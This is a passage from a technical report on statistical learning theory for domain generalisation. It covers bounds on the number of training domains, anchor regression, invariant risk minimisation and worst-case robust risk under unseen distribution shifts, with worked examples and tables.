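The improvement occurs only when one index is above $2/3$, the other is below it, and the sample sizes are within a certain range. The theory also assumes that the density does not change too abruptly within a small ball. Uniform, exponential and Pareto distributions meet this condition, but normal distributions do not. Zamolodtchikov notes that the upper bound still holds when both training samples come from sources other than the target, each with its own index. He suggests domain generalisation as a possible extension.

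## How many training domains does a learner need?

The rates in the previous section depend on the number of examples from one source. With several training domains there are two sample sizes, the number of domains $E$ and the number of examples $n$ in each. For example, if the domains are hospitals and the target is another hospital from the same population, the training hospitals are themselves a sample of size $E$.

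Take a fixed predictor whose error rate averages 20% over all hospitals and varies between them with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If we estimate the average from $E$ hospitals with $n$ films each, the estimate has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{E}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{En}.$$

With four hospitals and 1,000 films from each, the standard error is 4.05 points, and unlimited films from these hospitals would only reduce it to 4. Taking 4,000 films from 64 hospitals instead would reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points.

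*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) gives an upper bound: the expected risk on unseen domains is at most the training risk plus terms for the complexity of the predictor class and for sampling error. The sampling terms shrink as the number of domains and the number of examples in each grow. Because the number of domains is usually small, overfitting is a greater danger than in learning from a single distribution, and the best model for new domains should be simpler than the best model for the training domains.

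### A lower bound for randomly chosen domains

Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound for a learner that has unlimited data from each of $E$ random domains. In their hard instance, all domains share the same $m$ possible inputs, and each domain labels them with a list of $m$ random bits, one for each input. For each input, at least a fraction $(1+h)/2$ of the population of domains must give the same label, where the margin $h$ is between 0 and 1. With $h=0.2$, for example, the split can be no closer than 60 to 40.

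The learner's risk is its error rate averaged over the whole population of domains, so this is not a worst case over targets. The worst case is over populations. The best predictor gives each input its majority label. If the class of predictors has VC dimension $V\ge m$ and $E\ge V$, the theorem states that the minimax excess risk is at least

$$c\,\min\left\{\frac{m-1}{Eh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right\},$$

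where $c$ is a positive constant that Wang and colleagues do not specify.

The square-root term applies until $E$ reaches $(m-1)/h^2$, and the other term applies after that. Ignoring $c$, reaching an excess error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $(m-1)/\varepsilon^2$ domains if $h$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and $(m-1)/(h\varepsilon)$ if $h$ is larger. For $m-1=10$ and $\varepsilon=5\%$, these formulas give 4,000 domains for $h\le 0.05$ and 400 for $h=0.5$.

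A single input is enough to confirm the dependence on $\varepsilon$. Suppose its label is 1 in slightly more than half of all hospitals in one world, and in slightly less than half in another. Even unlimited films from a hospital reveal only that hospital's label, so the training data are equivalent to $E$ tosses of a slightly biased coin. The earlier calculation for noisy labels, with $p=q=1$ and $E$ in place of $n$, gives a minimum excess error of $1/(8\sqrt E)$, so no learner can guarantee an excess error of 1% or less with fewer than about 156 hospitals.

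The factor $m-1$ is doubtful for the instance that the paper describes. All domains share the same $m$ inputs, so unlimited data from one domain reveal that domain's label for every input. A learner can then take a majority vote over the $E$ domains for each input. The vote is wrong with probability at most $e^{-Eh^2/2}$, and a wrong vote adds $h$ to the excess error on that input, so the expected excess error never exceeds $0.61/\sqrt E$, however large $m$ is. When $h=1$, all domains have identical labels, so data from one domain reveal every label and the minimax excess risk is zero, but the formula gives $c(m-1)/E$.

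A factor of this kind appears if each domain contains only one of the $m$ inputs, as when each hospital uses one of $m$ scanner types. Each type then gets about $E/m$ votes, and the earlier calculation for $K$ types gives $\tfrac18\sqrt{m/E}$. Wang and colleagues leave domains with separate inputs to future work. Their argument safely supports only the claim that the required number of domains can grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, even with unlimited data from each.

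The theorem has been used to explain why specialised methods have done poorly on benchmarks. None of the seven datasets in DomainBed, a standard test suite for domain generalisation, has more than six domains. In WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, the number ranges from 5 to 120,084, and seven of the ten datasets have fewer than 350.

Having few training domains plausibly hurts a learner, but the theorem doesn't show how many would be enough, because $c$ is unknown. It also assumes that the target comes from the same population as the training domains, which isn't true of the original Colored MNIST benchmark. Even with a thousand more training domains with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.2, colour would still be the best guide to the label in training, and a learner that relied on it would fail on the test domain, where $p=0.9$.

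### Colored MNIST with up to 192 domains

Wang and colleagues trained nine algorithms from DomainBed on 2 to 192 domains, with default settings and five runs each. For Colored MNIST, they chose each training domain's $p$ at random between 0 and 1 and tested at $p=0.5$. The table gives test accuracy for ERM and three of the other algorithms. Group DRO minimises the highest loss over the training domains, MLDG simulates a shift during training by holding some domains out, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to learn features for which the same predictor is best in every domain.

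| Training domains | ERM | Group DRO | MLDG | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.1% | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 66.9% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 74.0% | 74.1% | 72.2% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 72.9% |

The best possible accuracy at $p=0.5$ is 75%, and ERM ends less than one point below it. Going from 4 to 10 domains improves ERM by more than five points, while replacing ERM with the best of these alternatives at 10 domains adds less than half a point.

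The distribution of images in Colored MNIST depends linearly on $p$, so pooling many domains with $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 produces data from almost exactly the test distribution. As $E$ grows, the task becomes ordinary learning with matching training and test data, so the experiment does not test extrapolation.

We can also calculate how much of the improvement comes from the number of domains alone. Suppose ERM has unlimited data and recognises every digit. It follows colour only if the average $p$ of its training domains is below 0.25 or above 0.75. With four random domains, this has probability 1/12, and the expected test accuracy is 72.9%, compared with 74.2% for six domains. The measured accuracies were 67.0% and about 71.4%, so most of the shortfall at these sizes must have other causes, such as too few images or imperfect training. Each domain contributed 7,000 images, so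 adding domains also added images.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of images per domain from 1,000 to 20,000 for ERM and IRM. Accuracy rose with the number of domains when there were at least 2,000 images per domain, but fluctuated when there were 1,000. They ran each setting only once, and the total number of images still grew with the number of domains.

The second dataset, Rotated MNIST, has the same limitation. The training domains contain digits rotated by random angles between 0 and 90 degrees, and the test digits are rotated by 45 degrees, the middle of that range. Accuracy again rose with the number of domains for most methods, although IRM's fell slightly once there were more than 100 domains.

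### Low error in almost every domain

A low average error can hide complete failures. A predictor that is always right in three quarters of hospitals and always wrong in the rest has an average error of 25%, the same as one that is wrong on 25% of cases in every hospital. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Cynthia Dwork, Lunjia Hu and Han Shao therefore fix a tolerable error rate $\tau$, such as 30%, and ask for a predictor that exceeds it in at most a small share $\gamma$ of new domains. The only assumption they make about how the domains are related is that some predictor in the class has an error somewhat below $\tau$ in all of them.

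The number of training domains a learner needs depends on how freely the predictors can succeed in some domains and fail in others. Given an error threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\eta$, the predictors shatter a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set into two parts, some predictor has an error below $\tau-\eta$ in every domain of the first part and above $\tau$ in every domain of the second. The domain shattering dimension $d_{\mathcal G}$ is the size of the largest set they shatter. If no predictor's error varies by more than $\eta$ between domains, the dimension is at most 1, because shattering two domains requires a predictor whose errors in them differ by more than $\eta$.

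Colored MNIST gives a dimension of 2 for predictors that use only shape and colour, with $\tau=30\%$ and $\eta=4\%$. In both the $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$ domains, following shape has an error of 25% and predicting the opposite of shape has an error of 75%. Following colour succeeds only at $p=0.1$, and predicting the opposite of colour succeeds only at $p=0.9$. Three domains are too many because a predictor's error is linear in $p$, so it cannot be low at two values and high at a value between them. The same class has a VC dimension of 4, since it can label the four combinations of shape and colour in all sixteen ways.

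The learner in the upper bound chooses the predictor whose highest error over the training domains is lowest. This is called min–max ERM. (Pooled ERM can fail here, by preferring a predictor with a lower average error that does badly in half the domains.) With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains in which the chosen predictor exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{d_{\mathcal G}\log^2E+\log(1/\delta)}{E}.$$

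Keeping that share below $\gamma$ takes about $d_{\mathcal G}/\gamma$ domains, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 40 for a dimension of 2 and $\gamma=5\%$. The number grows in proportion to $1/\gamma$, rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$ as in the coin-toss example, because some predictor is assumed to succeed in every domain, so one clear failure is enough to reject a candidate. Noise-free labels speed up ordinary learning for the same reason.

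A particular population can be much easier than the bound suggests. If $p$ is uniformly distributed and data are unlimited, min–max ERM follows shape unless the training values of $p$ all lie below 0.25 or all lie above 0.75. With four domains, this happens with probability 0.8%.

Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove a lower bound of order $\big(d_{\mathcal G}+\log(1/\delta)\big)/E$, which matches the upper bound up to the factor $\log^2E$. This lower bound does not hold for every family of domains. If the domains share no inputs, a learner that knows the family may be able to combine the right answers for all of them in advance, and it then needs no training domains, although the dimension may be large.

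The lower-bound construction therefore gives each domain in a shattered set a partner, which mixes an easy distribution, on which every predictor in the class is right, with a label-reversed copy of the original. For $\tau=30\%$ and $\eta=10\%$, the reversed copy makes up 2/7 of the partner, and no predictor can have an error below 22% on both members of a pair. The hard population consists mostly of the easy domain. The rest of its mass, $4\gamma$, is spread over $d_{\mathcal G}$ rare domains, one from each pair. If $E$ is well below $d_{\mathcal G}/\gamma$, the learner never sees many of the rare domains and has to guess which member of each unseen pair is in the population. Some predictor in the class has an error below 20% in all the rare domains, but the learner cannot tell which one. The lower bound applies to thresholds below 22%, a stricter goal than the 30% allowed by the upper bound.

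For a class of VC dimension $V$, the domain shattering dimension is at most of order $V\log(1/\eta)$, and some families of domains reach this order. Every class that is learnable from one distribution is therefore learnable across domains in this sense from finitely many domains. The number can be far smaller than the VC dimension suggests if the domains are similar.

The number of examples needed from each domain depends on the criterion. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) objects to a standard bound that lets the number of examples per domain fall to one as the number of domains grows, because this violates the assumption of sufficient data in each domain. The objection does not apply to average error, since with a fixed total of $En$ examples, the variance formula above is smallest when each comes from a different domain. For the criterion of Dwork, Hu and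 Shao, however, one example per domain can be useless. The two predictors with 25% average error, one moderately wrong everywhere and one completely wrong in a quarter of hospitals, produce the same pattern of errors when each hospital supplies a single film. With two films per hospital, the second predictor is wrong on both or neither, which distinguishes it from the first.

### When an adversary chooses the domains

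Both results so far assume that training and target domains are drawn at random from one population. The formulation that Dwork and colleagues developed for rural clinics drops this assumption and lets an adversary choose all $E$ training hospitals and the target clinic. It requires some predictor $f^*$ in the class to have an error of at most $\alpha$ at every training hospital, but does not guarantee that $f^*$ works at the clinic.

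No learner can guarantee a low absolute error at the clinic under these conditions, so Dwork and colleagues use a competitive benchmark. They choose a threshold $\beta>\alpha$ and keep every predictor in the class with an error of at most $\beta$ at every training hospital. At every possible clinic, the learner's error may exceed that of the worst of these predictors at that clinic by at most $\varepsilon$.

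The strength of the guarantee depends on which predictors survive. If the training hospitals are varied enough to eliminate every predictor that would fail at the clinic, the guaranteed maximum error is low. In the marker example from the start of the report, the rule that the marker means pneumonia and the opposite rule both survive, so the guarantee allows an error of 100%.

The question is then how many labelled examples the learner needs in total from the $E$ hospitals. For $\beta$ below 1/4 and a VC dimension $V$ of at least $10\log E$, the worst-case answer is, up to logarithmic factors,

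$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;E\,\big(V+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

The factor $E$ comes from predictors that fail at only one hospital. In the hard instance, one good predictor has an error of $\alpha$ at every hospital. The others form $E$ equal groups, and those in group $j$ have an error slightly above $\beta$ at hospital $j$ and $\alpha$ at every other hospital. Only films from hospital $j$ can eliminate group $j$, so the learner must collect a full sample at each hospital. At the clinic, the good predictor makes no errors and every other predictor is wrong half the time. Any learner with an error below 25% there has in effect identified the good predictor.

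By contrast, finding a single predictor that does well at all $E$ known hospitals takes only about $V+E$ examples, apart from factors that depend on the desired accuracy. Such a predictor may combine several members of the class by majority vote and fall outside the benchmark set, in which case doing well at the known hospitals doesn't guarantee that it will do well at the clinic.

The cost falls sharply if a surviving predictor may fail at a small share $\gamma$ of the training hospitals. The factor $E$ becomes $1/\gamma$, and for a fixed $\gamma$ the number of examples is of order $V$ instead of $VE$. Suppose $\alpha=10\%$, $\beta=20\%$ and $V=100$, and ignore constants, logarithms and the $\delta$ term:

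| Training hospitals | Examples, no failures allowed | Examples, failures allowed at 10% of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |

The learner can visit hospitals at random, because any predictor it still has to eliminate fails at more than a fraction $\gamma$ of them. It needs about $1/\gamma$ visits to find a hospital where such a predictor fails. With $\gamma=1\%$ that is about 100 visits, so the relaxation saves examples only if there are more than 100 hospitals.

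The relaxed requirement needs fewer training domains because its guarantee is weaker. In the hard instance above, every predictor fails at no more than one hospital, so none is ruled out when $E$ is larger than $1/\gamma$. The worst of them has an error of 50% at the clinic, and the relaxed guarantee then offers nothing better. The relaxation makes sense if a few training hospitals may be anomalous and success at the others is still good evidence of success elsewhere.

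In the worst case, labelled films from the clinic do not reduce the number needed from the hospitals until there are about $(V+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ of them, which is enough for the learner to do without the hospitals. For $V=100$ and $\varepsilon=5\%$, this is on the order of 40,000 films. If the best surviving predictor makes no errors at the clinic, the threshold drops to about $V/\varepsilon$, or 2,000 films. In the hard instance, a smaller sample from the clinic leaves too many candidates open, and eliminating those still takes a full sample from every hospital. Hanneke and Kpotufe's rate for a single source has the same either-or pattern.

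A few target labels can still be enough when the problem is easier. In the marker example, one labelled film from the new hospital shows which of the two rules is right.

Dwork and colleagues also apply the relaxed benchmark to hospitals drawn at random from one population. If $E$ is large compared with $d_{\mathcal G}/\gamma$, every surviving predictor exceeds the threshold by more than a small margin in at most a fraction of about $\gamma$ of new hospitals. For a fixed $\gamma$, this takes on the order of $V$ labelled films in total, compared with $VE$ in the earlier analysis of min–max ERM. The required number of hospitals still grows with the domain shattering dimension.

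### Number or spread

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, object that a shortage of domains cannot explain why ERM sometimes does well with only a few. They argue that the spread among the training domains matters more, and that a large spread brings even ERM close to a predictor that is stable everywhere. Their objection is consistent with the lower bound of Wang and colleagues, which shows that some populations of domains are hard for each learner, not that all of them are.

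Their main theorem cannot support the argument, because it is false as stated. It considers $E$ domains with noise-free labels and assumes that the KL divergence between any two is at most $\kappa$, where $\kappa\le\ln\frac{E-1}{2}$. For any estimate in the class, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of domains whose labelling function differs from the estimate by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

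$$1-\frac{\kappa+\ln2}{\ln(E-1)}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2E}}.$$

For $E=1{,}001$, $\kappa=5$ and $\delta=5\%$, this is about 21%. But "any estimate" includes one that is far from every labelling function, such as the opposite of the correct labels when all domains agree. For that estimate, the share is 100%. The theorem also treats $\kappa$ only as an upper limit on the spread, so its conditions allow identical domains. The first two terms have the form of Fano's lower bound on the error of a test, used here as an upper bound. A larger divergence can let a good learner tell the domains apart, but it does not make every estimate accurate.

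Zheng and Teng's experiments are relevant, although they do not isolate the influence of spread. In the first, a linear regression predicts $y$ from one of its causes and from an effect, which equals $y$ plus noise. The part of $y$ that the cause does not explain has variance 1. They report that models come closer to the true causal relation with thirty training domains, in which the variance of the noise in the effect ranges from 1 to 30, than with three, in which it is 1, 2 and 3.

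With unlimited pooled data, least squares gives the effect a weight of $1/(1+\bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the average noise variance. The weight should be zero, but it is 0.33 for the three domains and 0.06 for the thirty. A single domain with noise variance 15.5 would also give 0.06, and thirty identical domains with variance 2 would give 0.33. So in this example the average noise variance determines what pooled ERM learns, regardless of the number of domains or the spread between them.

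The second experiment keeps the number of domains at two. Zheng and Teng train on Colored MNIST with $p=0.1$ in one domain and either $p=0.2$ or $p=0.5$ in the other, test at $p=0.9$, and report better performance with $p=0.5$. This choice raises the average $p$ from 0.15 to 0.3, so with unlimited data pooled ERM switches from predicting from colour to predicting from shape, and its test accuracy rises from 10% to 75%. Two domains that both have $p=0.3$ would produce the same pooled data and predictor.

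Variation in $p$ across training domains can by itself help a learner that knows which domain each example came from. Suppose the two training domains have $p=0$ and $p=0.3$, so colour has an average error of 15%, while shape has an error of 25% in both. Pooled ERM follows colour because its average error is lower. Min–max ERM follows shape because colour's error reaches 30% in the second domain.

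Adding random domains from a population reduces the sampling limit for new domains from that population, and with enough of them the learner will also see most of the population's variation. If the target lies outside that population, the learner needs domains that vary in the relevant direction. For Colored MNIST with a target at $p=0.9$, one training domain at $p=0.8$ would help more than any number of domains with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.2.

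Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, proposes strong regularisation, a penalty on complicated predictors, when both domains and examples are scarce. The paper contains only upper bounds, so it does not lower the number of domains that the results above require. Its main bound on the target risk adds two terms to the training risk. The first depends on stability, which is the most that the training risk can change when one domain is replaced. The second depends on the average distance between training and target domains.

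The first term is too small. Its proof applies a standard concentration inequality to the average loss and then multiplies the permitted deviation by the total number of examples without justification. If a predictor is wrong half the time in each of 100 domains, and we observe one example from each, replacing a domain changes the observed error rate by at most one percentage point. Zheng's formula implies that with 95% probability the true error rate exceeds the observed one by no more than 0.12 points. But the observed rate has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the same inequality, applied correctly, gives a bound of 12 points.

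Correcting the first term would still leave the second, which does not shrink with more examples or more regularisation. For an error rate, the second term makes the bound useless once the average Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of difference that lies between 0 and 0.83, exceeds 0.35. Zheng acknowledges that nothing can be done about this term without access to the target.

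## What is the best achievable when training data do not reveal every direction of shift?

If no training domain varies in the way the target does, a learner needs an assumption that connects the target to the training data. A common causal assumption is that the inputs may change for any reason, but the mechanism that produces the label stays the same. An intervention changes the mechanism of one variable, as when an experimenter switches off a gene, and this can affect every variable that depends on it. A causal shift set contains all distributions that a stated list of interventions can produce.

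### The causal predictor under unlimited interventions

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example with one input $X$, a numerical label $Y$ and a hidden variable $H$ that influences both:

$$X=t+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

$H$ and the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables, and $t$ is an intervention on the input. In the training data, $t$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A linear predictor $bX$ makes the error $(1-b)t+(3-b)H+(1-b)\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_Y$, so its mean squared error is

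$$(1-b)^2t^2+(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1.$$

Least squares, which is ERM with squared loss, gives $b=5/3$. This is higher than the causal coefficient of 1 because a high $X$ suggests a high $H$, which raises $Y$ further. On the training distribution, least squares has an error of 3.67 and the causal coefficient has an error of 5. At $t=10$, the error of least squares rises to 47.7, while the causal coefficient's error stays at 5.

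If $t$ can be arbitrarily large, every coefficient other than 1 has unbounded worst-case error. The causal coefficient, 1, is therefore minimax-optimal among linear predictors, with a robust risk of 5. The same argument applies to linear causal models with many inputs. If a predictor has the wrong coefficients, some intervention changes its prediction by the wrong amount, and strengthening that intervention increases the error.

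This optimality depends on which variables the interventions can affect. If an intervention shifts $H$ by $t$ and none acts on $X$ directly, the error under the same equations is $(3-b)^2(t^2+1)+(1-b)^2+1$. At $t=2$, the error is 21 for the causal coefficient and 10.3 for least squares. The coefficient whose error is the same for every $t$ is now 3, and its error is again 5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar example in which the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every size of shift in $H$. A causal predictor is therefore safe against changes to the inputs but can do poorly if the hidden causes of the label change.

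### Anchor regression and bounded shifts

In practice, interventions are limited in size. If the shift set allows only $t^2\le\gamma$, the best coefficient in the example is $b=1+2/(\gamma+2)$ and the minimax risk is $5-4/(\gamma+2)$. The table compares the largest errors over this set.

| Largest allowed $t^2$ | Least squares | Causal coefficient | Best coefficient for this set |
|---|---|---|---|
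| 1 | 3.67 | 5 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 5.44 | 5 | 4.43 |
| 100 | 47.7 | 5 | 4.96 |

A nonlinear predictor cannot improve on the last column if $t$ may also be random with a mean square of at most $\gamma$. When $t$ is normal with variance $\gamma$, the input and label are jointly normal, so the best predictor of $Y$ is this linear one.

Anchor regression finds the best coefficient from training data, without knowing the causal equations. It needs an anchor, a recorded variable $A$ that nothing else in the system influences, such as the experimental batch or the hospital. The method splits the prediction error into the part that a linear function of $A$ can predict and the remainder. It then minimises

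$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{remainder})^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{part predicted by }A)^2\big].$$

In the example, $A$ is the training value of $t$, so the part it predicts is $(1-b)A$, whose mean square is $(1-b)^2$. Multiplying this by $\gamma$ gives exactly the error that a shift with $t^2=\gamma$ would cause. Because the model is linear, training shifts of size 1 are enough to calculate the effect of much larger ones.

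The method coincides with least squares at $\gamma=1$. As $\gamma$ grows, it approaches the instrumental-variables estimate, which uses only the variation caused by the anchor and equals the causal coefficient here. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the penalised error equals the robust risk over shifts whose strength is limited by $\gamma$. If the anchor also influences the label or the hidden variables directly, the method protects against shifts of that kind too, although the training data may no longer determine the causal coefficients.

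All of these shifts must lie in directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training. A larger $\gamma$ allows stronger shifts but does not add any directions.

### Why invariance across domains can mislead

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes it as minimising the total training risk under that constraint. The hope is that a relation that holds in all training domains will also hold in new ones.

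An example shows why this requires many domains. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and two unstable features are independent and normal given the label, with variance 1. Their means are $(y,3y)$ in one training domain and $(3y,y)$ in the other. Each feature's distribution changes between the domains, but the sum of the features has mean $4y$ in both, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in each. IRM will include the sum because doing so lowers the training risk. In a new domain with means $(-y,-3y)$, a classifier that uses only the sum is wrong more than 99% of the time.

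A third training domain with means $(2y,y)$ would show that the sum is unstable, because its mean there would be $3y$. With $d$ unstable features of this kind and $d$ domains whose means are linearly independent, some combination of the features always looks stable, but no combination does once there are $d+1$ domains in general position. IRM therefore needs more training domains than there are unstable features, even with unlimited data from each domain.

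Kostin and colleagues cite Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, among the works showing that invariance-based methods often fail on new domains when the training data do not identify the invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct a nonlinear predictor that agrees with the invariant one on most training data but behaves like ERM when the test mean is far from the training means. Checking invariance on the training domains can't detect this, because the predictor's behaviour changes only where there are almost no training data.

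Colored MNIST has one unstable feature, colour, and two training domains, so it meets the counting condition. But practical versions of IRM use a weaker test of invariance. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the linear version can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can do worse than ERM in new domains.

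For example, suppose the label, shape and colour in Colored MNIST are encoded as $+1$ or $-1$, error is measured as squared error, and shape is right 90% of the time instead of 75%. The linear test requires only that multiplying the predictor by a constant would not reduce its error in any training domain. The predictor $0.8\times\text{shape}$ passes, with an error of 0.36 in every domain. The predictor $0.625\times\text{shape}+0.331\times\text{colour}$ also passes, with errors of 0.24 and 0.30 in the training domains with $p=0.1$ and $p=0.2$, so linear IRM selects it over shape alone. At $p=0.9$, its error rises to 0.76. Its sign still follows shape, so the shift makes the size of its predictions less accurate but does not change its classification error rate. The full definition of IRM would reject this predictor, because the average label for a given combination of shape and colour differs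 between the training domains.

Kamath and colleagues trace the failure to this gap between the linear version and the full definition. They find that the problems occur even when the training distributions are known exactly, and that small samples make them worse because IRM is extremely sensitive to sampling. These results concern particular methods and leave open the best that any method could do when training domains are too few or too similar.

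### Which models fit the training data

Kostin and colleagues answer this question for a linear model. In domain $e$, the inputs $X_e$ (a vector of $d$ numbers) and the label $Y_e$ satisfy

$$X_e=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y_e=\beta^{*\top}X_e+\xi.$$

The shift $A_e$ differs between domains and is independent of the noise $(\eta,\xi)$. The coefficients $\beta^*$ and the noise distribution are the same in every domain. The two noise terms may be correlated, as in the example with the hidden variable $H$. When they are, the distribution of the label given the input can change between domains, so this is not covariate shift. One training domain is an unshifted reference with $A_0=0$.

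A learner that knows the training distributions exactly can compare each domain with the reference. If a domain raises the mean of one input by 1 and the mean label rises by 2, that input has a coefficient of 2. A change in an input's variance also reveals its coefficient. If an input never shifts, the learner cannot tell whether its association with the label comes from $\beta^*$ or from correlated noise.

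Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the space of all directions in which the training domains shift, and let $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ be the part of $\beta^*$ in these directions. The training data determine $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ but are compatible with every coefficient vector

$$\beta^{\mathcal S}+\alpha,\qquad \alpha\perp\mathcal{S},$$

as long as the correlation between the noise terms changes to compensate. Without a limit on $\alpha$, a shift in an unseen direction could have any effect, and the minimax risk would be infinite. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that the length of $\beta^*$ is at most a constant $C$, which the practitioner has to choose. The unknown part can then have a length of at most

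$$C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\|\beta^{\mathcal S}\|^2}.$$

For example, if $C=5$ and the identified part has length 3, the unknown part has a length of at most 4.

### The worst-case robust risk

At test time, the shift may combine seen and unseen directions. Kostin and colleagues limit its second moment by

$$\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{test}}A_{\text{test}}^\top]\preceq\gamma M+\gamma' RR^\top,$$

where $\preceq$ means that the mean square of the shift in any direction is at most what the right side gives for that direction. The matrix $M$ covers directions in $\mathcal{S}$, and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors outside it. So $\gamma$ controls the strength of seen shifts and $\gamma'$ that of unseen ones.

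A predictor's robust risk now depends on $\alpha$, which the learner does not know. Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk as the largest robust risk over all models that fit the training distributions. Its minimum over predictors $\beta$ is an identification limit, because the definition assumes unlimited data.

The calculation is short. If the true coefficients are $\beta^{\mathcal S}+\alpha$, a shift $A$ adds $(\beta^{\mathcal S}+\alpha-\beta)^\top A$ to the error that $\beta$ makes in the reference domain. Since $A$ is independent of the noise and the noise has mean zero, the mean squares add up. In the unseen directions, the worst $\alpha$ has length $C_{\ker}$ and points the opposite way from $\beta$. This gives

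$$\mathfrak{R}(\beta)=\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta\|\big)^2+\gamma\,(\beta^{\mathcal S}-\beta)^\top M(\beta^{\mathcal S}-\beta)+R(\beta;P_0),$$

where $P_0$ is the reference distribution.

Now consider the predictor $\beta^{\mathcal S}$, which uses the known coefficients in the seen directions and ignores all others. The middle term is zero for every $\gamma$, because this predictor responds to seen shifts by exactly the right amount. Its worst-case robust risk is $\gamma'C_{\ker}^2+R(\beta^{\mathcal S};P_0)$. No predictor can have a risk below $\gamma'C_{\ker}^2$, since the first term is always at least this large. The minimax value $\mathfrak{M}$ therefore satisfies

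$$\gamma'C_{\ker}^2\ \le\ \mathfrak{M}\ \le\ \gamma'C_{\ker}^2+R(\beta^{\mathcal S};P_0).$$

Without unseen shifts, the limit stays bounded however strong the seen shifts become. In the one-input example in the table above, it approaches 5. Unseen shifts make the limit grow in proportion to $\gamma'$, because no predictor can compensate for an effect whose size and sign are unknown. This growth disappears if $C_{\ker}=0$.

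The theorem of Kostin and colleagues gives the exact limit when $\gamma'$ is above a threshold. The best predictor then has $R^\top\beta=0$, which means that it ignores the unseen directions entirely. Below the threshold, their general formula is only a lower bound. They also calculate how fast the limit rises at first. For very small $\gamma'$, the increase is about $\gamma'(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top\beta_0\|)^2$, where $\beta_0$ is the best predictor without unseen shifts. (They state this for the whole risk divided by $\gamma'$, but it holds only for the increase over the risk at $\gamma'=0$.)

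### A case with two inputs

Suppose there are two inputs and the training domains shift only the first. The noise in the inputs has identity covariance, and the noise in the first input is uncorrelated with $\xi$. The second input has a least-squares coefficient of 1, but its true causal coefficient $\alpha$ can be anywhere between $-1$ and 1 because $C_{\ker}=1$. At test time, only the second input shifts.

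All reasonable methods agree on the first input's coefficient, so the only choice is the coefficient $b$ of the second. Above the residual variance of least squares in the reference domain, the risk to minimise is

$$\gamma'(1+|b|)^2+(b-1)^2.$$

The first term is the largest error the shift can cause, and the second is the error added in the reference domain by departing from least squares. For $\gamma'<1$, the best choice is $b=(1-\gamma')/(1+\gamma')$, which gives a limit of $4\gamma'/(1+\gamma')$. For $\gamma'\ge 1$, the best choice is $b=0$, which gives a limit of $\gamma'+1$.

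| Unseen shift $\gamma'$ | Best $b$ | Limit | Least squares ($b=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0396 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| 25 | 0 | 26 | 100 |

Least squares is nearly optimal for very small shifts, but its excess approaches four times the limit for large shifts. The theorem guarantees that ignoring the second input is optimal beyond a threshold, which is 2 in this case, but ignoring it is already optimal from $\gamma'=1$.

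Kostin and colleagues define the limit as a minimum over linear predictors. In this case, a two-point argument extends it to all predictors. Suppose $\gamma'=4$, the shift and the noise are normal, and there are two possible worlds. The true coefficient is $+1$ in the first, which has probability 3/8, and $-1$ in the second, which has probability 5/8. The training data and the distribution of test inputs are the same in both worlds, so the learner cannot tell the worlds apart. When the second input is $x$, it adds $x$ to the expected label in the first world and $-0.6x$ in the second. The weighted average is zero, so ignoring the second input is best on average. Doing so gives an excess of 5 in both worlds, so every predictor has an excess of at least 5 in at least one of them.

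The method with the best guarantee does not always have the smallest excess. At $\gamma'=4$, least squares has an excess of 16 if $\alpha=-1$, 4 if $\alpha=0$, and 0 if $\alpha=1$. Setting $b=0$ gives 5, 1 and 5. Least squares is the better choice whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.375, but we cannot tell from the training data whether it is.

Anchor regression has the same problem as least squares. In this case, it gives the second input a coefficient of 1 whatever its penalty, because the anchor never moves that input. In general, the worst-case risk of either method grows with $\gamma'$ at the rate $(C_{\ker}+r)^2$, where $r$ is the length of the method's coefficients in the unseen test directions. The limit eventually grows at the rate $C_{\ker}^2$. The possible improvement is therefore large only if $r$ is large compared with $C_{\ker}$, and there is none if least squares already ignores the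 unseen directions. With $r=1$, the ratio between the two rates is 4 for $C_{\ker}=1$ and 1.21 for $C_{\ker}=10$.

### Simulations and gene-expression data

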